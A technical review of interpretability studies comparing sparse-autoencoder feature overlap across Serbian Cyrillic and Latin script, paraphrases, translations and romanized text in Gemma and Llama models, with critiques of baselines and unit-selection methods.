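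The last two columns suggest what kind of feature changes with the script. If many active features marked text as Cyrillic or Latin, two unrelated sentences would share more features when they were in the same alphabet. They do in the 270M model, by 0.06, but in the 27B model the difference is less than 0.01. Script detectors, like the Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues found, therefore seem to make up very little of the larger model's active sets, at least at the last token. The features that differ between the two versions are more likely tied to the particular sentence, and might respond to its content in only one alphabet or to particular strings.

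Sharing an alphabet with English makes little difference to how much Serbian overlaps with it. In the 27B model, Serbian overlaps with unrelated English sentences by 0.16 in both Latin and Cyrillic script, and the two scripts differ by at most 0.02 in any of the five models. Averaged over models, unrelated Serbian and English sentences have a similarity of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts. Karne infers that the models treat the two forms of Serbian as closer to each other than either is to English, although the two forms have no word tokens in common.

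### Does the script matter less than the wording?

Karne also makes a stronger claim, that changing the script alters the active features less than paraphrasing does within one script. In the March data, this claim rests on an average overlap of 0.58 between scripts and 0.54 between Serbian paraphrases. The difference is small for 30 sentences, and Karne's tables give no confidence intervals. It also isn't consistent across models. In the 270M model, paraphrasing left much more overlap than changing the script did (0.61 against 0.50), and the 1B model shows practically no difference. The claim holds from 4B upwards, and in the 27B model the difference is a much more convincing 0.15.

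The apparent effect of wording also depends on the paraphrases. Replacing one word would change few features, while rewriting the whole sentence might change most of them. Transliteration doesn't vary this way, because it always changes every letter. The claim is therefore only that transliteration changes fewer features than these particular paraphrases do, and other paraphrases might give a different result.

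Translation errors may also bias the comparison. They don't affect how well a script pair matches, because both versions contain the same mistake. But a mistranslated paraphrase may no longer mean the same as the original, which would lower the overlap for paraphrases and make the effect of changing script look smaller by comparison. Karne had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, check the March translations. Some errors probably remain, since native speakers had to correct many of the June study's Serbian paraphrases even though a newer model produced them. Errors would have to be common to explain the 0.15 difference in the 27B model, but they could easily account for a difference of 0.04.

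The two changes also seem to affect many of the same features. In the 27B model, the same sentence in the other script shares about 79% of its features, and a paraphrase in the same script shares about 67%. If the changes removed features independently, a paraphrase in the other script would share about 53% (79% of 67%), but it shares about 64%. Changing the script of a paraphrase lowers J only from 0.50 to 0.47. One explanation is that an active set has a stable part, including the features that fire on almost any Serbian sentence, and a fragile part that either change can disturb.

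Karne notes that the overlap for cross-script paraphrases stays between about 0.46 and 0.49 across all five models. Karne suggests that larger models get better at recognizing the same content across scripts but also become more sensitive to word choice, and that these two trends cancel out. The table fits this explanation, since overlap rises in the script column and falls in the same-script paraphrase column. Karne presents it as a hypothesis that needs further testing.

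### Script, wording, language and meaning

The June study takes 300 sentences from FLORES+, an updated version of the FLORES collection, about 100 each from news, instructional and travel texts. They average around 20 words. Karne analysed every layer of Gemma-3-27B using SAEs with 16,384 features, and varied script, wording, language and meaning in separate comparisons:

| What differs | Texts compared | Mean Jaccard | Features shared | Karne's reference value |
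|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin | 0.73 | 84% | Serbian Cyrillic and an unrelated Russian sentence |
| Wording | English and an English paraphrase | 0.63 | 77% | 1.0, for identical texts |
| Language and wording | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | 67% | Serbian Cyrillic and an unrelated sentence in Serbian Latin |
| Script, language and wording | English and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 56% | English and an unrelated Russian sentence: 0.13 |

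An earlier version of the paper gives 0.66 for wording, which does not change the ranking. Changing the script again has the smallest effect, now with ten times as many sentences.

The script figure comes from Serbian and the wording figure from English, so the two also differ in language. This probably didn't decide the result. In the March study, paraphrases in the 27B model had a similarity of 0.48 in English and 0.50 in Serbian, both well below the 0.65 for a change of script.

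Native speakers checked the paraphrases for meaning and naturalness, and corrected 12 of the 300 English ones and 28 of the Russian ones. None of the four comparisons in the table uses the Serbian paraphrases, which were much less reliable. The advantage of script over wording therefore depends on the English paraphrases, which were the best of the three sets.

The last row is the strongest evidence that some features respond to meaning. An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase have no words or alphabet in common, yet they share about 56% of their active features, compared with 23% for an English sentence and an unrelated Russian one. Karne's abstract compares a peak of 0.57 with a baseline of 0.13, but the peak comes from the best layer and the baseline is an average over layers. When both are averaged, the figures are 0.39 and 0.13, still a threefold difference.

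Overlap varies considerably between layers. Overlap between English and Russian drops in the first few layers, rises to a peak a little below the middle of the network and then declines towards the output. Overlap between the two Serbian scripts stays high for most of the network and drops sharply near the end, plausibly because the last layers prepare the next token, which has to be in the right alphabet. Karne mentions earlier research that supports this explanation but makes no strong claim about it, partly because overlap between English paraphrases stays roughly flat over the same layers.

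Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, had found a similar pattern in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. They compared paragraphs in English, French and Chinese using the same measure, but their features came from a different kind of network, one that approximates the model's computation instead of rewriting its activations. Features were highly language-specific at the beginning and end of the model and more often shared in the middle. Claude 3.5 Haiku also showed more overlap than a smaller model did, and the increase was especially large for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the pairs without a common alphabet. Translation changes much more than script, so this isn't a direct replication, but overlap also grew with model size in the Serbian data.

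### Comparing the numbers across studies and models

For Gemma-3-27B, the similarity between scripts is 0.65 in the March study and 0.73 in the June study. The SAEs changed along with the data, so the increase doesn't show that better data revealed more invariance. The March study used medium-sparsity SAEs and the June study used sparser ones. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) lists a target of about 10 to 20 active features per token for the sparser SAEs and 30 to 60 for the medium ones. A smaller active set may contain mainly the strongest features, which could be the most likely to stay active when the script changes. Each shared feature also changes J more when the set is smaller. With 22 features in each set, sharing 19 instead of 18 raises J from 0.69 to 0.76.

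The June sentences are also longer, which alone may raise the overlap. In a preliminary note from September 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that translated texts share more features as they get longer. They compared the first and last sentences of English and French paragraphs. In matching paragraphs, the last sentences tended to overlap more than the first ones, while in unrelated paragraphs they tended to overlap less. If the increase came from features that fire regardless of meaning, the overlap should not have fallen for unrelated paragraphs. The researchers concluded that the model builds a fuller representation of a text as it processes more of it. A 20-word sentence gives the model more context than a 10-word one, so the short March sentences may understate how much the two scripts share.

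Karne repeated the June comparisons on Gemma-3-1B and Gemma-3-12B and found the same overall pattern, with script overlap the highest in both. In March, script and paraphrase overlap had been level for the 1B model, so the ranking in small models seems to depend on the sentences or the SAE settings.

The pattern also held in Llama 3.1 8B, with SAEs from a separate project, Llama Scope. Changing the script again left the most overlap, and the overlap between English and Russian still peaked in the middle layers. But the similarity between scripts was only 0.48, or about 65% of features shared, compared with 0.73 for Gemma-3-27B. Llama 3.1 8B is a smaller model from another company, and its SAEs have twice as many features and a different training method.

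One training difference in particular could contribute to the gap between 0.73 and 0.48. *Beyond a Bag of Features* explains that the Gemma SAEs must reconstruct the activations several times, first with a small part of their dictionary and then with larger parts. This pushes the small part towards coarse features that fire in many contexts, and such features may be more likely to stay active when the script changes. Without matched SAEs on both models, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the models themselves. The replication supports the order of the four comparisons, but it gives no reason to treat 0.73 as typical of language models.

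### Choosing the baseline

A baseline should differ from the main comparison only in that its two sentences are unrelated. For Serbian script pairs, this means comparing a Cyrillic sentence with an unrelated one in Latin script, as the March study did. Lindsey and colleagues followed the same principle when they compared translated paragraphs with unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

The June study uses a different baseline for the script comparison: a Serbian Cyrillic sentence and an unrelated Russian one, which have only the script in common. The reasoning seems to be that the main pair shares everything except the script, so the baseline pair should share only the script. This baseline measures the overlap that a common alphabet produces on its own, but not the overlap two Serbian sentences would have just because both are Serbian, which is part of the 0.73.

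Karne already includes a better baseline for the script comparison, but uses it to judge the effect of language. This baseline pairs a Serbian Cyrillic sentence with an unrelated sentence in Serbian Latin. The baseline Karne uses for script, which pairs Serbian Cyrillic with unrelated Russian, would suit the language comparison. Karne plots both baselines across all layers, so a reader can swap them.

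Using unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts would probably raise the script baseline somewhat, because unrelated sentences in one language tend to share more features than unrelated sentences in two. In the March study, such pairs had a similarity of 0.21 in the 27B model, against 0.16 for unrelated Serbian and English sentences. A shift of this size would matter little for a result of 0.73. For the 270M model, though, the choice of baseline would change the conclusion. Its script overlap of 0.50 is twice the 0.25 similarity between unrelated Serbian and English sentences, but only 0.08 above the 0.42 between unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts.

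The wording comparison has a ceiling of 1.0 but no baseline of unrelated sentences. Karne omits one because two texts cannot have the same wording and different meanings. Comparing unrelated English sentences would still show how much overlap to expect from English text in general. The March study used this baseline, which was 0.19 for the 27B model, compared with 0.48 for English paraphrases.

### Reading one token or all of them

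All of Karne's main results come from activations at the last token, the only ones that can reflect the whole sentence. They may not reflect all of it equally, because the model uses them to predict what comes next. A feature that fired strongly on "disease" early in a sentence may be inactive by the end. Overlap at the last token can therefore be high even when the active features differ more earlier in the sentence, and the two versions often end in the same full stop.

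Karne tried two ways of combining all the tokens. Averaging over them gave erratic results, and taking the maximum gave values too close to 1.0 to distinguish one comparison from another. Since neither alternative gave usable results, the paper overstates how robust its results are to pooling (the way of combining tokens), which it claims alongside robustness to SAE width and sparsity.

The failure may be due to the alternatives more than to the features. Karne's procedure chooses a token first and then encodes its activations with the SAE. If the pooled versions likewise pooled before encoding, the SAE received a mixture of values from different tokens, which the model never produces at a single token. SAEs learn from activations at single tokens, so their output on such a mixture may not mean much.

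A researcher can avoid this by encoding every token separately and then combining the features. Lindsey and colleagues did so by counting every feature that fired anywhere in a paragraph, and their measure separated translations from unrelated text. Such a count would include the disease feature even if it fired only on the word for disease. However, if the tokenizer cuts one version into more pieces, each feature has more chances to fire in that version. Nobody seems to have applied this method to Serbian script pairs yet.

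### Features close to their threshold

A slight weakening can push a feature below its threshold if it is already close, so Karne checked how many active features were close to their thresholds at layer 31. The median active feature fired at 1.67 times its threshold, and 11.6% of active features were within 10% of theirs. Karne concludes that the active sets consist of clearly engaged features.

This is convincing for most features, but 11.6% of an average set is two or three features, and J is sensitive to changes of that size. If all of these marginal features dropped out in the other script, other marginal ones replaced them, and nothing else changed, J would be about 0.79. This is an extreme case, since many marginal features presumably fire on both versions, but some of the gap between 0.73 and 1.0 may still come from small shifts in activation strength rather than from features that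 respond to only one script.

Comparing the strengths would help to separate these possibilities, because J gives every active feature the same weight. Two versions that differed only in their weakest features would get the same score as two that differed in their strongest, even though active features at the 95th percentile were almost six times as strong as those at the 5th at layer 31. J also doesn't identify which features were lost. A sentence about an epidemic could keep 84% of its active features in the other script and still lose the one labelled "diseases and conditions", which is why Karne also measured how often individual labelled features miss.

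## Why romanized text appears to give the opposite result

Verma and colleagues romanized text in nine languages, including Hindi, Urdu, Russian and Chinese, and reached a conclusion that appears to contradict Karne's. In their Llama and Gemma models, the native and romanized forms of a language activated nearly disjoint sets of units. The Jaccard similarity between these sets was usually below 0.3, and the similarity between romanized text and English was close to zero. They conclude that models process different scripts largely separately, even for the same language.

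Both results can be true because the two projects measured different things. Karne compared all the features active on a sentence, while Verma and colleagues compared only units that respond much more to one language, or a few, than to the rest. These units are a small minority, and they are the most likely to depend on how a language is written.

### Choosing units that single out a language

A unit here is either an SAE feature or a neuron, and a neuron is a single value inside one of the model's MLP blocks. Each layer has an MLP block, which processes every token separately, and an attention block, which moves information between tokens.

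To choose the units, Verma and colleagues used a measure called language activation probability entropy. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced it to find the neurons behind a model's ability in each language. For each unit, a researcher first measures pₖ, the share of tokens in language k on which the unit is active. Dividing by the total over all languages gives

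qₖ = pₖ / (p₁ + p₂ + …),

and the entropy is

H = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + …).

H is close to zero if nearly all of a unit's activity comes from one language. It reaches its maximum, which is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 for four languages, if the unit is equally active in all of them. Some invented figures show how this works:

| Unit | Hindi | Russian | Chinese | English | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, native scripts | 60% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0.40 |
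| B, native scripts | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.39 |
| C, native scripts | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1.39 |
| A, all romanized | 60% | 30% | 30% | 2% | 1.11 |

Unit A would count as a Hindi unit. Unit B is just as active on Hindi but would be left out because it has the highest possible entropy. Unit C would also be left out, though it might be a perfect disease detector that fires on the few tokens about disease in every language.

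Other thresholds make concepts even less likely to be selected. Verma and colleagues kept an SAE feature only if, in at least one language, it was active in 98% of the examples and on 10% of the tokens. No feature for disease could pass, because most sentences aren't about disease. For neurons, they discarded any whose activation probability didn't reach the 95th percentile in any language, then took the 1% with the lowest entropy. In the largest model Tang and colleagues studied, the same percentile cutoff required a neuron to be active on more than half of a language's tokens.

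Very few features pass this kind of filter. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) adapted the measure to SAEs and found 540 language-specific features among about two million in Llama 3.2 1B, or roughly two per language in each layer. Verma and colleagues used the same SAEs with a somewhat looser rule, but their estimates for some languages in Gemma were still unstable because so few features qualified.

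An example from Tang and colleagues suggests that the selected neurons are partly specific to the written form. When they switched off the neurons for Simplified Chinese, the model answered a question in a mixture of Traditional characters and English.

### What romanization does to the selection

Verma and colleagues ran the whole selection separately on native scripts, romanization with diacritics, and romanization without them, then compared the resulting sets. A unit can therefore drop out even if its response to Hindi stays the same. In the last row of the table, unit A is still active on 60% of Hindi tokens, but it now also responds to romanized Russian and Chinese. Its entropy rises from 0.40 to 1.11, so it may no longer qualify as a Hindi unit.

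Spanish can be used to measure this side effect because it already uses the Latin alphabet, so romanization only removes its accents. If its overlap is below 1.0, the cause must be the missing accents or the changes to the other languages. Verma and colleagues report that Spanish had higher overlap than the other languages, and its overlap would be a better ceiling for them than 1.0.

The near-zero overlap with English is also less surprising because a unit active on both English and romanized Hindi would be less specific to either, and so less likely to be selected. English sets may also be small, which would limit the Jaccard similarity. Tang and colleagues found 836 English neurons in their largest model, compared with about 5,000 to 6,000 for each other language. Even if all 836 also belonged to a set of 5,000, the similarity would be only 0.17.

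The neurons identified as English may be the wrong ones. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the entropy measure treats neurons as either on or off and counts every negative value as off, so it would miss a neuron that takes distinctive negative values for English. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the English neurons chosen by entropy had no measurable effect on the model's English, while removing those chosen by comparing full distributions of values clearly harmed it. The low overlap with English is good evidence that romanized Hindi doesn't activate English-specific units, but we can infer little from it about units that the two might share.

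### How separate the sets are

"Nearly disjoint" describes the smallest model better than the larger ones. Verma and colleagues report a Jaccard similarity of about 0.11 for Llama 3.2 1B and 0.25 for Llama 3 8B. If the sets are equal in size, the native and romanized forms share about 20% of their selected units in the smaller model and 40% in the larger one. Two random sets, each containing 1% of a model's neurons, would have a Jaccard similarity of only about 0.005. So a substantial minority of the selected units are selected for the language in both scripts.

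Differences within a single script also change the selection. The two romanized versions overlapped only slightly more with each other than with the native text, although both use Latin letters and differ only in marks such as the accent in *kauśala*, which is absent from *kausala*. Verma and colleagues take this as further evidence of sensitivity to spelling. It also means that a low overlap between Devanagari and Latin text cannot be attributed to the change of writing system alone.

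Their word-order experiment shows that the selection can be fairly stable. They shuffled the words within each sentence and selected the units again. In the larger models, overlap with the original selection was around 0.60, or 75% of units shared, and for several languages with distinctive scripts in the 1B model it often exceeded 0.7. Noise in the method alone therefore does not explain the low values for romanization. A program that splits text at spaces would hardly change Chinese, Japanese and Thai, which are written without them, but Korean and the Cyrillic languages use spaces and were also very stable. The selected units seem to respond mostly to which words or characters occur and much less to their order.

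The overlap also varies by layer. In Llama 3.2 1B, neuron overlap rose to about 0.3 near layer 9, while SAE feature overlap stayed low throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, both rose in the middle layers. Gurgurov and colleagues found a compatible pattern with everyday romanized Hindi and Arabic. They averaged each sentence's activations and trained a simple classifier to tell the scripts apart. Its accuracy was almost perfect in the later layers, where the two versions had also become less similar, but close to chance in the early layers. The early result is odd because the two versions enter the model as different tokens, so the late separation is the safer finding.

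This near-perfect accuracy is compatible with Karne's high overlap because a classifier can identify the script from one reliable difference, even if nearly everything else is the same.

To learn what the surviving units encode, Verma and colleagues also tested how well a unit's average activation in each language predicts properties of that language, such as its family, grammar and sound system. Units selected in both the native and the romanized version predicted these properties best. Units that survived word shuffling had no such advantage. Language family was predictable from early layers, but sound systems became predictable mainly in the deepest ones.

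Each prediction has only one data point per language, and the score uses the best-predicted property in each group, so the absolute scores are weak evidence. The comparison between groups of units is more useful and supports a less stark reading of the paper's main result, in which some of the selected units follow the language and many others follow its written form.

### Comparing the designs

The Serbian and romanization studies differ in almost every choice that could affect overlap:

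| | Karne (June study) | Verma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Units compared | All active SAE features | Neurons and SAE features selective for language |
| Unit of comparison | One set per sentence | One set per language, from a whole corpus |
| Tokens | Last token of the sentence | All tokens |
| Written forms | Two native alphabets | Native script and rule-based romanization |
| Part of the model | Residual stream | MLP blocks |
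| Main model | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.2 1B |

The first row probably matters most. Suppose a Serbian sentence has 22 active features in each alphabet, and 19 of them are the same. The Jaccard similarity is then 0.76, close to Karne's result. If a researcher selected only the features that depend on the alphabet, the same sentence would give a similarity of zero.

*Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence that selection lowers overlap. For each of 18 languages, it lists the neurons active in every sentence and, separately, those the entropy measure selected. The selected neurons overlapped much less between languages than the always-active ones, even though the models and texts were the same. This comparison was between languages, not scripts, so it shows the direction of the effect but not how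 much of the gap between Karne's and Verma's results selection explains.

A corpus-level feature set also measures something different from a sentence-level one. The Hindi set can include features that are not active on the last token of a particular Hindi sentence, and it will exclude a feature for that sentence's topic. Verma and colleagues did not measure whether a sentence about disease activates the same disease feature in both scripts.

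The results may also differ because the studies examined different parts of the model. Each attention and MLP block adds its output to the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer. Information about a sentence's meaning can remain in that total even if a particular MLP block does something different for each script. Verma and colleagues looked only at MLP blocks and list this as a limitation. Gurgurov and colleagues worked mainly on the residual stream and attention, and they leave open whether language-selective MLP neurons help determine the script.

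Some of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing a large model with a small one. Karne's additional test on Llama 3.1 8B gave an overlap of 0.48, while Verma and colleagues found about 0.25 on the closely related Llama 3 8B. These values mean that about 65% and 40% of units were shared, respectively. The remaining difference is large, but much smaller than the one between 0.73 and 0.11. Overlap also grew with model size in both projects, although Verma and colleagues emphasize that it remained low.

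### How many features are specific to a script

Cohere Labs' 2026 work on Tiny Aya gives an idea of how common the different kinds of feature are. Tiny Aya is a model with 3.35 billion parameters, built for more than 70 languages. The researchers trained an SAE with 16,384 features on layer 28 of 36 and recorded when each feature fired on about 1,000 parallel sentences in 61 languages. In the general-purpose version of the model, they classified the features as follows:

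| Kind of feature | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Universal: fires broadly across scripts | 12,504 | 76% |
| Mixed | 2,640 | 16% |
| Script-specific: at least half of its firing in one script | 975 | 6% |
| Language-specific: at least 60% of its firing in one language | 226 | 1.4% |

Three regional versions of the model gave similar results, with 76% to 79% of features universal. If other models are like this one, a study that selects for language or script will discard most of what the model represents.

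Because Irish text activates so many features per token, Irish at first accounted for 752 of the 941 language-specific features. To correct for this, the researchers gave each language an equal share of the total firing, which reduced the language-specific group to 226. Irish and Welsh still made up 52% of that group, and 40 of the 61 languages had at most one such feature. The script-specific count is more informative, but both counts depend on cut-offs that the researchers did not vary.

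The 76% is probably somewhat too high. The count used a setting at which about 140 features were active per token, compared with 64 in training, so some weak features that fire on almost anything counted as universal. The figures also come from a single layer and a single training run.

More importantly, the count used each language only in its usual script. A universal feature might respond to full stops or numbers instead of a concept. A feature that seems to detect Thai script might instead detect the Thai language, since the two always occur together in this data. Script pairs could separate these possibilities, but the study didn't include any. Its percentages also describe the SAE's whole dictionary, not the features active on a typical sentence. Features that mark a language or script tend to fire often, so they could make up more than 7% of the features active on a given sentence.

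### Whether good translation rules out undertraining

A model that had seen little romanized text might not understand it, in which case low overlap would reflect unfamiliarity rather than a general separation between scripts. To test this, Verma and colleagues gave the models eight worked examples in the prompt and had them translate native and romanized sentences into English. They scored the results with BERTScore, which uses another language model to compare a translation with a reference. They argue that the larger models translated romanized text well, so the low overlap must be a lasting feature of how the models work.

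Their own scores support this for only a few languages:

| Language | Llama 3 8B, native | Llama 3 8B, romanized | Gemma 2 9B, native | Gemma 2 9B, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Russian | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Bulgarian | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Hindi | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Chinese | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Bengali | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
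| Marathi | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Urdu | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Korean | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Japanese | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.19 |

Russian and Bulgarian lose relatively little of their score. Spanish does too, but its script didn't change, so its result doesn't measure the effect of romanization. Hindi loses considerably more, and the other six languages lose more than half of their score in both models. Llama 3 8B evidently understands very little romanized Japanese or Korean.

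The contrast between Hindi and Urdu is informative because the two languages are so similar. The converter cannot reliably restore the vowels missing from Urdu's script, so its output is harder to read than the romanized Urdu that people write. The low score may therefore reflect the conversion as much as the model's training. Romanized Chinese has a similar problem. The low overlap in these two cases does not show how the model would treat the same information in another script.

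The problem is worse for Llama 3.2 1B, the model used for most of the paper's main results. Its romanized scores were between 0.07 and 0.14 for seven of the nine languages that changed script. The average romanized score across all nine rose from 0.16 in this model to 0.33 in Llama 3 8B, and the average overlap rose from 0.11 to 0.25. This is what one would expect if understanding romanized text increased the overlap, but two models are too few to establish a relationship.

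The appendix makes a more careful claim than the main text, that the results rule out undertraining as the *sole* explanation. Russian supports this claim if its overlap is also low. The model can translate romanized Russian almost as well as Cyrillic, so a lack of understanding cannot account for much of the separation. The two tests differ slightly, though, because the eight examples in the translation prompt could help the model recognize the romanized form, while the units were selected on text without such examples. A direct check would compare each language's loss in translation quality with its overlap. If Japanese and Urdu overlapped no less than Russian, undertraining would be a poor explanation.

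### What remains to be separated

No study has yet varied the selection of units, the naturalness of the text and the part of the model examined separately. Gurgurov and colleagues come closest to connecting the conflicting results, since they used everyday romanization and studied the residual stream. They found that they could switch a model's output script while mostly keeping the output's meaning. But they didn't measure the overlap of SAE features, so their results cannot be compared directly with those of studies that did.

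Applying the entropy measure to Serbian would isolate the effect of selection. A researcher could choose Serbian-specific units once from Cyrillic text and once from Latin text, keeping the texts in all other languages fixed. Low overlap between the two sets of units would show that language-selective units depend on script even when both scripts are in normal use. High overlap would suggest that Verma's result comes from romanization or from the particular languages studied.

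The converse experiment would apply Karne's sentence-level comparison to Hindi written in Devanagari, in everyday Latin spelling and in the ICU converter's spelling. If the everyday spelling shared most of its active features with Devanagari and the converter's output did not, the converter's unnatural spelling would be responsible for the low overlap. Running both experiments on the MLP blocks and the residual stream of the same model would show how much the results depend on which part of the model is examined.

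## Testing a single feature's label in a second script

In the second half of the June study, Karne took individual features with labels such as "Olympic athletes" or "mice" that fire on a sentence in both English and Russian, and checked whether they also fire on the same sentence in Serbian. In roughly a fifth to a third of cases, they did not. In the deeper layers, they failed to fire clearly more often when the Serbian was in Cyrillic than when it was in Latin script, although only the letters differed.

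Some of these failures are labels that hold in English but not in Serbian. However, Karne also inspected a sample by hand and found that many of the sentences did not contain the labelled concept in any language.

### From a label to a prediction

The test uses layers 16, 31, 40 and 53 of Gemma-3-27B, for which Neuronpedia has labels. Its unit is a feature paired with a sentence. A pair enters the test if it meets three conditions:

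1. The feature fires on the English original.
2. The feature fires on a Russian paraphrase of that sentence.
3. The feature's automatic label describes content.

As in the overlap comparisons, a feature counts as firing only if it fires on the last token. Requiring it to fire in both English and Russian removes features that respond only to English words or to one alphabet.

For the third condition, Karne had a language model sort the 5,238 labels that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written. It rejected 1,744, mostly because they described spelling, formatting or specific tokens. The label "head and", which Neuronpedia shows for a feature at layer 16, is probably of this kind. Such features must be excluded because a feature for Cyrillic letters, for example, should behave differently in the two scripts.

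Let P be the set of pairs that remain at one layer. For any other version v of the sentences, the miss rate is

miss(v) = (pairs in P whose feature does not fire on version v) / (all pairs in P).

Karne computed this rate for an English paraphrase, the Russian translation in FLORES+, and the Serbian translation in each script. The English and Russian rates measure how often these features fail to fire in a language where they have fired before.

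Feature 4327 at layer 40, for example, has the label "Olympic athletes". It fires on an English sentence about Maciej Krezel, a visually impaired Polish skier, and on the Russian paraphrase, so this feature and sentence are one of the 2,143 pairs in P. The feature also fires on the Serbian sentence in Latin script but not in Cyrillic, so the pair counts as a miss only in Cyrillic. Across the whole layer, about 476 pairs (22.2%) were misses in Latin script and about 556 (25.9%) were misses in Cyrillic.

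The disease feature, 8424, belongs to the same layer but counts the other way, as a Latin miss.

### Miss rates by layer

The table gives the rates for labels by Claude Sonnet, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian translation | Serbian, Cyrillic | Serbian, Latin | Cyrillic ÷ Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% (12.5–18.4) | 16.6% (14.5–18.8) | 21.3% (15.8–28.8) | 20.8% (15.9–27.4) | 1.02 (0.91–1.12) |
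| 31 | 9.2% (7.0–11.6) | 13.7% (12.3–15.2) | 22.6% (20.3–25.1) | 20.4% (18.1–23.4) | 1.11 (1.01–1.19) |
| 40 | 9.1% (7.7–10.5) | 15.6% (14.0–17.1) | 25.9% (23.4–28.6) | 22.2% (19.9–24.6) | 1.17 (1.09–1.26) |
| 53 | 7.3% (5.8–9.0) | 15.4% (13.5–17.2) | 34.6% (30.7–38.6) | 25.6% (22.1–29.6) | 1.35 (1.23–1.49) |

Most of these intervals come from resampling whole features, because one feature can supply many pairs. The Russian intervals treat every pair as independent, so they may be slightly too narrow.

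The English rate halves between layers 16 and 53, the Russian rate barely changes, and the Serbian rates rise, most of all in Cyrillic. Karne attributes this order to how common each form is in training text.

The last column is the most relevant to script. At layer 16, the features miss the two scripts about equally often. From layer 31 onwards, they miss Cyrillic more often, and the interval for the ratio excludes 1. The ratio's interval can exclude 1 even where the separate Latin and Cyrillic intervals overlap, because Karne compares the scripts on the same features and sentences. A feature that misses a lot tends to raise both rates, and the ratio removes much of that shared variation.

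However, a ratio near 1 does not establish script invariance, because misses in Cyrillic alone and misses in Latin script alone cancel out. At layer 16, the miss rates of 20.8% and 21.3% could come from almost the same pairs, in which case the features responded differently to the two scripts in as few as 0.5% of pairs, or from entirely different pairs, in which case they did so in 42%. At layer 53, they responded differently in at least 9% of pairs. A count of the pairs with misses in both scripts would give the exact percentage at each layer.

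#### Unrelated sentences

Karne also checked that the features are selective by running them on unrelated sentences, where they should not activate. They stayed inactive in 77% to 96% of cases, depending on the language and layer. So even at layer 53, a feature is far more likely to activate on a Serbian version of its sentence than on unrelated Serbian text.

The features are less selective at layer 16, where they fire on more than a fifth of unrelated sentences, than at layer 53, where they fire on about one in twenty. A feature that fires on almost anything rarely misses, so unselective features lower the table's miss rates for layer 16.

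Dividing each miss rate by the corresponding rate for unrelated sentences gives a rough correction. A result of 0 would mean that the features never miss, and 1 would mean that they fire no more often than on unrelated text. For Serbian in Latin script, the result is 0.27 at both layers 16 and 53. For Cyrillic it rises from 0.27 to 0.36, and for English it falls from 0.19 to 0.08. The rise in Latin-script misses may therefore only reflect more selective features in the deeper layer, but the gap between the scripts at layer 53 remains after the correction. The baselines at layer 16 have wide intervals, from about 66% to 93%, so none of these values is precise.

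#### Other labels, topics and models

Karne repeated the analysis with labels from a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. At layer 53 the features missed 22.3% of pairs in Latin script and 30.3% in Cyrillic, a ratio of 1.36 (1.25 to 1.47). The ratios at the other layers were also close to those for Sonnet's labels.

This agreement provides only limited support, because the labels only determine which features enter the test, and both sets of labels draw on the same features and activations. When Karne dropped the label condition, the ratios were again similar. The Cyrillic disadvantage therefore applies to features that fire in both English and Russian, regardless of their labels.

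The label condition did raise the Latin miss rate at layer 16, from 14.4% to 20.8%. It removed 150 of 437 features, but these accounted for 3,705 of the 4,777 pairs. The removed features evidently fired on many more sentences each than the remaining ones, and missed less often.

Foreign names could also produce a script gap, since a name like Krezel looks different in Cyrillic. Karne therefore split the results by topic. The Cyrillic rate was 1.14 to 1.23 times the Latin rate in every group, and each interval excluded 1. Karne concludes that names do not drive the effect, because it also appears in topics with few names. Science and technology, with a ratio of 1.14, supports this reasonably well. Travel, the other example, is weaker support because one of its sentences names the Loire, the Rhine, the Danube and the Erie Canal. Comparing sentences with and without names would be a better test.

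The gap between scripts also grows with depth in the smaller models. At the deepest layer tested, the ratio was 1.33 (1.20 to 1.50) for Gemma-3-12B and 1.18 (1.00 to 1.42) for Gemma-3-1B. The 1B model's features did badly in both scripts, missing 58% of pairs in Cyrillic and 49% in Latin, so its smaller ratio doesn't mean that it handles Cyrillic better. Karne has not run the label test on models outside the Gemma family.

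### Where "four times" comes from

According to Karne's abstract, content-labelled features miss Serbian up to four times as often as they miss a rewording within English. That figure comes from layer 53, where the average miss rate is 30.1% for Serbian and 7.3% for English. The Serbian rate is only 1.4 times the English rate at layer 16, and about 2.4 times over the four layers together. It is never quite double the Russian rate.

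Much of the fourfold difference comes from the falling English failure rate. If English had stayed at 14.8%, the Serbian rate at layer 53 would be only twice as high. The difference also looks smaller when measured by successes, since the features fire on 93% of the English paraphrases and 70% of the Serbian sentences. The ratio is larger in the 1B model, where the Serbian failure rate at the deepest layer tested is nine times the English rate.

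The comparison also favours English by design. Karne tested only features that had already fired on an English sentence and a Russian one, which removed features that work poorly in those languages but kept those that work poorly in Serbian. If Karne had chosen features that fire on Serbian and Russian, those that respond to Serbian but not to English would have counted against English instead. There may be few such features, but this selection method misses them. The measured gap is therefore best treated as an upper bound on how much worse the features handle Serbian.

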